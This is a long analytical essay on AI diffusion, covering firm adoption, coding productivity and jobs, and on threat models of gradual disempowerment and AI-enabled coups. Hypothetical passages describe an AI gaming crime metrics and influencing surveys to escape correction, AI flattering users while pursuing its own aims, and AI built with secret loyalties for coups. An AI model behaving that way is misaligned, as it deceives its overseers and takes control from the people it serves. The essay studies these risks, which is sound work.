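Growth models estimate what AI could do once people use it for most work, but they leave out much of what must happen first. Companies have to turn capable models into products, learn to use them, and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, while the AI Futures Project expects advanced AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies did. There is now enough data on firms, programmers and jobs to test parts of both forecasts.

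### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will transform the economy gradually because a new method changes little until people use it. They present this as the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to it. Their term "normal" also covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

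Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that calling AI a normal technology does not mean it is predictable either. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, published a forecast of AI up to 2026. They found his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but thought he had mostly got the direction of the social effects wrong, which he conceded.

The essay distinguishes between inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the spread of AI into four stages, each with its own speed limits.

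| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same popular ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
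| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

The gap between a method and a useful product can be large. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. A tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

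Later stages also slow earlier ones, because developers need feedback from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a newsletter article about the essay, compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero took about three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars took about two decades to develop, because developers had to test each version on real roads before they could safely expand testing. Also, much of the knowledge AI would need about a workplace is either a trade secret or something employees have never written down.

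Narayanan's main historical analogy is the electrification of factories. According to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*, engineers had most of the basic technology by the early 1890s, but electricity supplied 5% of power in 1900, 53% in 1920 and 78% in 1930. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved them little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the work. An IMF (2025) article cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, partly because industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

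The analogy works better for the last stage than for early adoption. Factory owners had to buy motors and often put up new buildings, whereas AI runs on computers and phones that people already own. A hospital could give every doctor a chatbot in a day, but deciding which of the chatbot's suggestions need checking and who is responsible when one harms a patient could take years.

### The case for faster diffusion

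Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence was a list of about 50 ways in which institutions use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most of these institutions still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, and argues that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads.

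A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It attributes this speed to how general and humanlike AI is. People can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, so they can use it without redesigning their work.

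Counts of users exaggerate how much has changed, because someone who asks a chatbot one question counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That much use would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but they cost far more, and people may have used them more heavily.

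The AI Futures Project answers that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. This is a fair objection, because a government adviser could change a country's trade policy with one question to a chatbot. But it doesn't make the number of users a better measure, since neither figure measures what people achieved with AI that they could not have achieved without it.

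The two groups also disagree about whose adoption matters. The AI Futures Project cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. It admits that AI will face more barriers in industry, especially where firms need robots or have to refit factories. But it expects much more capable AI to help overcome them, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

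The reply also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades may show only that AI learned inefficiently from its data. More efficient learning would shorten training but not necessarily testing. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a new system is no worse, its makers would need to drive it about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Simulations could reduce that mileage only if regulators trusted them.

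### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI in producing goods or services, but it now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses AI only to write advertisements might have answered no to the old question but clearly counts under the new one, so a jump in reported use when the question changed does not mean that adoption jumped.

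Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) found that the share of firms using AI, as measured by the old survey question, rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. With the new question, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Even a steady rise from 17% to 20% over that period would be growth of only about 50% a year. Firms expected modest growth, with 20% to 23% planning to use AI within six months. Such plans have been accurate before. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms said they would be using AI by the middle of the year, and about 9% were.

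The share of firms using AI understates how many people work where it is in use, because a corner shop counts as much as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a special supplement to the Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. In August 2026, *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* still showed a gap between small and large firms, with roughly a fifth of the smallest and more than a third of the largest using AI.

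Workers report more use than firms do. Allen cites another survey, from November 2025, in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The surveys differ in respondents and methods, but we would expect this gap if many employees use AI without their employer's involvement, as the AI Futures Project describes.

AI has spread quickly for a technology that most people first encountered when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Comparing its spread with electricity's is misleading because the 5% figure for electricity in 1900 is its share of all the power used, while a firm today counts as an AI user if it has used AI at all in the past two weeks.

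### From more code to more software

AI has spread furthest in programming, so that is the best place to see what heavy use achieves. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for review and the company accepts.

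*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Each active developer submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of the increase, because developers chose when to start using the tools and other things at the company were changing too. The study therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. Its preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026.

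Even that figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare AI adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted it, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%. Neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate the effect of AI by attributing the steep rise in early 2026 to the date instead.

The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but this measure would not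 detect working code that will be hard to maintain.

He and colleagues did not measure how valuable the added code was. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because its engineers had unlimited use of AI tools. Spending on one of those tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July 2025 and April 2026. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Most large organisations, such as banks, depend heavily on old software.

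In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, from code to finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows developers' output after they adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

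| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step toward something a customer can use. The figure for releases may be slightly too low because it includes no contribution from agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues did not estimate that contribution because those agents cannot release software directly.

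Demirer and colleagues then looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared from 2025, though the size of the increase varied widely between marketplaces. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the new apps were poor or people needed more time to find the good ones.

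An earlier estimate shows a similar gap. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. The 3.6% figure covers older tools and includes programmers who barely used AI, so it is compatible with the larger gains Demirer and colleagues found among adopters.

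All these studies could miss value that never appears in a public release. Demirer and colleagues did not cover software that companies write for their own use, and AI may be making more of that software worth writing. In a McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI.

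### Profits and jobs

The McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026* by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, also asked about profits. It drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use, compared with fewer than one in five firms in the Census survey. The McKinsey figures therefore describe large and relatively enthusiastic users better than they describe ordinary businesses.

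Between 2025 and 2026, the share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%, although 80% said it made them personally more productive.

People tend to overestimate such personal gains, as METR found in its experiments with programmers. But AI can be useful even when profits stay flat. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may force them all to lower their prices, so that customers get the benefit.

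The survey also suggests that managers expect AI to cut jobs sooner than it does. In 2025, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, but 39% predicted cuts over the following year. Radiology is an older example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and that they don't base this on any identified task at which radiologists beat AI.

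Openings for beginners can shrink even when the workforce as a whole is stable. Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from America's largest payroll company in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that once generative AI became widespread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

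Remote work could also explain the decline in young workers' employment. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, and firms may hire fewer beginners when experienced colleagues are not in the office to train them. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues still found the decline after they excluded jobs suited to remote work, which makes this explanation less likely but does not prove that AI was responsible. If AI caused the decline, the effect is serious for young workers, but it is far from the general unemployment that Vinge expected near the Singularity.

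### A lag or a lasting limit?

AI often produces large gains in single tasks but much smaller gains in what an organisation delivers. This may be because organisations have not yet adapted to AI, like factories that still had a single large motor. Demirer told Eastwood that the results reflect workflows from before AI. He suggested that companies use smaller teams and put more people on the later stages, such as releasing and maintaining software.

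The company that He and colleagues studied shows that this can happen quickly. It moved much of its reviewers' work to AI within months when they could not keep up. The McKinsey survey provides weaker support. Nearly three quarters of the respondents who reported the largest benefits had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But only 92 respondents were in the first group, successful companies may find it easier to reorganise, and McKinsey sells advice on reorganising.

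The other reading is that some steps will stay slow. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, so even unlimited code would add only a limited amount of finished software. Customers' limited time for apps is another bottleneck, which developers cannot remove by reorganising, so ten times as many apps will not get ten times as much use.

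If the gap is a lag, releases should keep rising as firms reorganise, even if AI stops improving, but if it is a lasting limit, better coding tools will add less and less. The two explanations are hard to test because firms learn to use AI while it improves. He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of learning and better AI by looking for jumps in output after three major models came out. They then tested their method on August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an apparent jump just as large.

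The lag seems to explain code review better, because AI has already taken over part of it. Demand for apps seems more like a lasting limit. The estimate of 0.25 can't show which explanation is right, because it describes how developers worked between 2022 and 2026 and could change if AI also took over testing and releases.

### Would more capable AI spread the same way?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI that does part of a job while people do the rest, so firms have to reorganise to fit the two parts together. An AI system that could do the whole job might require much less reorganisation, since it could take over a role the way a new employee does. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to jobs in this way, and that firms which adopt it early will outcompete the rest, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. The record of coding assistants cannot rule this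 out, because they do only part of a job.

Surveys of ordinary firms would also be a poor early warning of AI improving itself. The AI Futures Project expects this to start inside AI companies within two to ten years of 2025. If it did, the Census figure could still be near 20% while it was under way.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI helps or harms people only when someone deploys it. The argument is convincing where processes outside AI limit the speed of change. A five-year drug trial takes five years no matter who designed the drug, and courts don't hear cases faster when lawyers write their briefs faster. The argument is much less convincing for AI research, where the developer and the user are the same company and a new model can start work on the day its training ends.

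## Could ordinary AI take power away from people?

AI can change who makes decisions even where it adds little to output. The software company that He and colleagues studied wanted to produce more code. It ended up handing much of its code review to AI, though it had not set out to reduce human oversight.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of whole societies without any one AI system taking over. People's influence would shrink as AI replaced them step by step in the economy, culture and the state, though they might stay numerous and prosperous throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. They could still keep their formal authority. Parliaments, for example, might continue to pass laws that had little effect.

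### Why institutions serve people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep institutions roughly in line with their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without them. A government that lets its people starve soon runs short of soldiers and tax revenue, and a company that gives outrageous orders may drive employees to quit or talk to journalists. Culture has had a similar limit, since a way of life that left people unable to work or feed themselves could not last.

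AI would weaken this influence by doing the same work more cheaply. Each replacement can make sense by itself. A firm that keeps its human accountants has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and a ministry that drafts its rules without AI falls behind the companies it regulates. People could lose influence this way even if nobody wants that result and no AI system seeks power. AI could also make institutions that already profit from harming people better at it. An online casino, for example, could use AI to identify the customers most likely to become addicted.

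When people lose power in one area, they can then lose it in others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour AI. People who lose their wages may come to depend more on the state for protection, just as the state has less need of them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this process starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state.

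### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

AI could free a government from the pressure to accept limits on its power when it needs taxes. Charles I of England faced that pressure in 1640. He had governed without Parliament for eleven years, living on old fees and levies, but he had to recall it because he needed taxes to fight the Scots, and its members used the opportunity to demand limits on his power.

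Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and household spending. A tax strike that halved those taxes would cost the government 40% of its revenue. Now suppose AI takes over most work, and the government collects $300 billion from AI companies and only $10 billion from everyone else. A strike that halved the $10 billion would cost the government 1.6% of its revenue.

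The citizens might be better off, since the government has three times as much to spend on them. But they have lost one way to make it spend that money on them. That leverage passes to AI companies, which can threaten to move their data centres abroad. The government has less financial reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because healthier and better-educated workers no longer bring in much revenue. If it also automates its police and offices, a general strike won't stop it from functioning. Elections might still be enough to protect people, but a government that wanted to postpone them would have less to fear.

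Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose revenue comes largely from resources such as oil. Gulf monarchies such as Qatar give their citizens little say in government, but they tax them lightly and spend generously on them, even though foreigners do most of the work. The comparison therefore supports the argument about what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, where people lose influence while living well, but not the argument about absolute disempowerment, where they can no longer secure even basic necessities.

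Oil doesn't always weaken democracy. Norway was a stable democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and remains one. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and in 2011 reported no such effect. AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because it could replace the human soldiers and officials that even the richest oil state needs.

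*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens (fragments of text) that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could replace lost revenue, but it would not by itself restore citizens' leverage, because the state would still depend on AI for revenue. Citizens would be safer if they also had a legal right to a share of the money, provided the courts could enforce it.

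### Getting what you measure

Christiano described an earlier version of the problem in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. For example, a campaign can find out by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal, because it can try vast numbers of strategies for reaching a measurable one.

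Suppose a city tells an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first the system may send patrols where they are most useful, but later it may discourage people from reporting crimes because that lowers the figure more. Officials can switch to a better measure, such as a survey of victims, but then the system can improve its score by influencing their answers. Christiano expects such repairs to work until the systems become too complicated for people to correct unaided. He expects people to then use more AI to help correct them, but that AI will also pursue something measurable.

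He calls this "going out with a whimper" and thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Christiano's scenario requires more capable AI than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that no longer need people, and a government can stop depending on taxpayers even if its AI is no cleverer than the taxpayers. Christiano worries that people will no longer be able to understand or correct institutions, but they lose the ability to correct a system only if it can outmanoeuvre them.

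### When nobody can refuse an order

A small group could also take power deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). So far, anyone seizing a country has needed many people to obey. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but other commanders obeyed.

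Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to them personally. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI that others install in military systems. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy and break into computers.

Making AI obedient does not prevent a coup, because the plotters need a system that obeys them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to let outsiders check AI for hidden loyalties and to design it to refuse to help with a coup. They also want governments to buy critical systems from several suppliers. These measures would partly replace soldiers' ability to refuse orders, but they work only if the people in charge of the AI cannot secretly remove them.

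### Substitution or superiority?

| Route to lost influence | What AI has to do | Must it surpass people? |
|---|---|---|
| The state stops depending on taxpayers | Most paid work, at a lower cost | No |
| Institutions pursue measures that people can't correct | Plan and persuade well enough to defeat human checks | Yes, at those tasks |
| Leaders replace soldiers and officials | Security and administrative work, obediently | No |
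| A small group keeps the best AI for itself | Design weapons, plan strategy and attack computers | Yes, at those tasks |

The first route may not require superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that are more competitive than people in almost all roles, but a machine can be more competitive just by being cheaper. A firm may prefer an AI clerk that makes more mistakes than a person if it costs a hundredth as much. Even if the whole AI workforce together counted as a superintelligence, people would lose the same amount of influence.

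People can also lose influence well before AI replaces everyone. A ruler who wants to put down protests needs to automate the police, but can leave most other jobs to people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI. If those teams win customers but their work poorly reflects their human members' values, culture and the economy could start to drift away from human values while people still have jobs.

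*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. This is a good objection to the claim that people would lose influence everywhere. If AI stopped improving while robots were still poor at physical work, manual workers would keep some bargaining power. The objection is weaker against the claim that AI could automate a single institution, such as a police force, because AI might already be good enough for that when progress stopped.

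### Would ownership and honest advice be enough?

Davidson considers the gradual disempowerment of all humans much less likely than a concentration of power among a few people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if AI did all the work without earning wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%.

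A rough calculation shows how much a tax like that could matter. Suppose the law allowed AI-run companies without human owners, and these companies started with 1% of all wealth. Suppose also that they reinvested everything they earned, while people spent half of what they earned. With a 10% annual return, the companies would own half of all wealth after about 99 years. With a 30% return, that would take about 37 years. A 50% tax on the companies' returns would stop their share from growing.

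That leaves plenty of time at ordinary rates of growth, but a government still has to pass the tax and enforce it. Property depends on the state's protection, and people without wages would have little to fall back on if that protection failed. Ownership also protects only owners, and the poorer half of American households hold about 1% of the country's shares. Davidson accepts this, and agrees that most people could lose power through market forces without anyone plotting to seize it.

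Davidson doubts that the same forces could disempower the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies. They would keep their formal positions, and truthful AI could warn them in advance. Defenders of Kulveit's argument reply that leaders can keep formal powers they can no longer use in practice. British laws still need the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. The monarchy's history also supports Davidson's view, however, because English kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed. Today's leaders would probably resist too, even without warnings from AI.

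Honest AI may do less for people other than its users. A ministry's AI could serve the ministry faithfully while the ministry neglected the public. Even people who receive a good warning may be unable to act on it alone, just as two countries in a prisoner's dilemma can both see where a race leads and still take part in it.

Davidson also expects the process to be slow enough for people to study the problem and correct it. Meanwhile, millions of superintelligent AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, could work on making AI serve human interests better. If gradual disempowerment happened without a Singularity, with AI staying near the human level, people would not have that help, though they would have more time.

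Time helps only if people can still reverse course. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how competition could lead companies to hand decisions to AI, then add more AI to keep up with one another, until nobody could remove it without wrecking essential services. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Christiano compared this kind of dependence to delegating work to 100 billion employees who could together stop you from taking it back. But people can depend on a system and still control it. A city needs its electricity grid, yet its residents still decide who runs the grid and what they pay for power. They would lose control only if they could no longer change the rules or the supplier.

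In his most sympathetic version of the argument, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. They sell AI that flatters its users and spends some resources on worthless aims of its own. Buyers gain an advantage over other people, so they find reasons to think the AI's behavior is fine. Those who object use less AI and lose influence. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still guesses that everyone being disempowered while AI is technically under control is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

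### What the evidence covers

Formal work has not yet tested the argument. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) measures people's economic power by their share of all labour income. It assumes that wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work, so that w = w₀e^(−λL), where w₀ is the original wage, L is AI's share of labour and λ sets how fast wages fall. This assumption builds the collapse of people's power into the model. The measure also ignores ownership, so a country whose citizens owned all the AI and lived on its profits would score zero.

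On culture, *Memetic Capture* claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, citing a single work from 2014. Later experiments have had more mixed results. During the 2020 American election, researchers switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. After three months, these users were no less polarised than those who kept the algorithmic feeds. The experiment could not show what would happen if a whole country changed its feeds, but it does not support the idea that the algorithm alone was causing polarisation.

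*Who's in Charge?* looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It counted cases where the AI risked distorting a person's view of reality, replacing their own judgement of what matters, or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they became more common over time. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This supports one part of the argument, because a company that trains its AI to please customers would be under pressure to make the problem worse. However, the study examined individuals, and letting a chatbot write a difficult message to a partner doesn't reduce a person's influence over the state.

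Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting such a loss by tracking people's share of economic output, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how much governments rely on AI to write and apply laws. These figures would measure how far AI had replaced people, but not whether people could still get the outcomes they wanted. A better test would be whether institutions still change what they do when most people want them to, even when the change hurts the companies that supply their AI.

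## Would avoiding the Singularity also avoid the transformation?

A government that automated its police and offices with ordinary AI would change its relationship with its citizens, even if nobody ever built a superhuman mind. Conversely, a company could build such a mind while most people went on working as before. How intelligent AI becomes and how widely people use it are separate matters, so there are four cases to compare.

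| Case | What changes | How fast | Policies that could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in wide use | Nearly all work, research and government | Perhaps a few years, depending on factories, energy and experiments | Limits on training and AI research beforehand; rules on use only if people can still control the AI |
| Superintelligence in a few data centres | At first, mainly who holds power | Perhaps months, with little sign of it outside | Limits on compute and AI research, inspectors inside AI companies, security against theft |
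| Weaker AI in wide use | Jobs, prices, public services, and who has influence over the state | Years to decades, though suddenly in some industries | Taxes, liability, licensing, labour law, rules for police and military AI |
| Weaker AI in little use | Programming and a few other fields | Slowly | Restrictions on use would prolong it; training and subsidies would end it sooner |

### What a ban would leave in place

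An effective ban on superintelligence would rule out the two cases that involve it, but how much automation remained possible would depend on which AI systems the law prohibited. In November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These two measures would affect the economy very differently. A pause would leave firms with roughly the AI they already have, which is good at programming but cannot do most physical work. A ban on superintelligence alone would let developers keep improving AI until it could do almost any job. Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast of explosive growth does not require AI more intelligent than that, as long as the AI workers and robots are cheap enough.

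On the same day, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A law that banned only AI above that threshold would permit AI a hundred times as capable as any person, if anyone could measure capability that way.

A ban could even speed up automation. AI companies use much of their compute for experiments and training. If the ban stopped that work, they could use the same chips to run existing models for customers, and their engineers could concentrate on making those models reliable. But some investors are probably paying for chips because they expect far more capable AI, and a ban would give them a reason to stop. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

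### What slow adoption would leave possible

Slow adoption of AI across the economy does not prevent runaway progress inside an AI company, because the company can use its own models. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that three of the unreleased models behind METR's findings at Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic needs customers for their money and for what it learns from them, but its own research can speed up before most of the economy adopts AI.

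Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes an extreme version, a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. Superintelligence arrives while governments and other institutions are much as they are now. Forethought considers this path unusually dangerous but thinks people pay too much attention to it, partly because it is easy to picture. Technologies rarely improve in large jumps, and today's AI already seems close to causing major changes by itself.

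### Common ground between two forecasts

People who disagree about how soon AI will transform the world often agree about the next few years. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI that automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. In November, writers from both sides set out what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Some of them had met at a workshop that summer to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

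Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect that people who lose a task to AI can probably switch to another, and that AI research will speed up, but not dramatically, because some part of the process will always limit the pace. If someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, they think the result would not be normal at all.

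Both groups thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. They expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but none of them would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Even so, they expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

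They also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. This already looks doubtful for mathematics. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that others have independently verified it. The proof does not strictly contradict the prediction, because a person took part, but it comes much closer to independent discovery than the joint article would lead readers to expect.

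Both groups support independent audits of AI during and after training, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They oppose letting current AI run critical systems by itself, because nobody has solved alignment. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and governments should watch for one. So someone can favour wide use of weaker AI and still want strict oversight of the companies that might build something stronger.

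The groups still disagree about how anyone would get to strong AGI. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. At the time of the article, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2030, co-author Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by training larger language models. In their view, AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

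Their argument is convincing for work such as running a hospital, where an AI system would have to make decisions and see what went wrong. It is weaker for AI research, where much of the feedback comes from computers. A system could become superhuman at AI research while knowing little about hospitals, and then find methods that let it learn hospital work from far fewer examples. Superintelligence could emerge from a few data centres without warning if the system then needed only a few weeks of experience, but not if it still needed years.

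In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, moved its forecast dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Unlike the group, he puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below half, though not far below. He also warns that some people are overreacting by expecting superintelligence in 2027.

### Would weaker AI in wide use last?

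Anyone who wants the benefits of automation without the Singularity needs AI to stay permanently below superintelligence, but it is hard to say where superintelligence begins. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

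Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI worker, each as good as a competent professional and ten times as fast. They do ten million worker-years of work a year, or 42 million if they work around the clock instead of 40 hours a week. UNESCO counted about nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. Whether this AI workforce is a superintelligence depends on the definition.

| Definition | Does the workforce qualify? |
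|---|---|
| Speed superintelligence | Perhaps, if ten times human speed is fast enough |
| Collective superintelligence | Perhaps, if the copies cooperate well |
| Quality superintelligence | No, since no copy can do anything a person can't |
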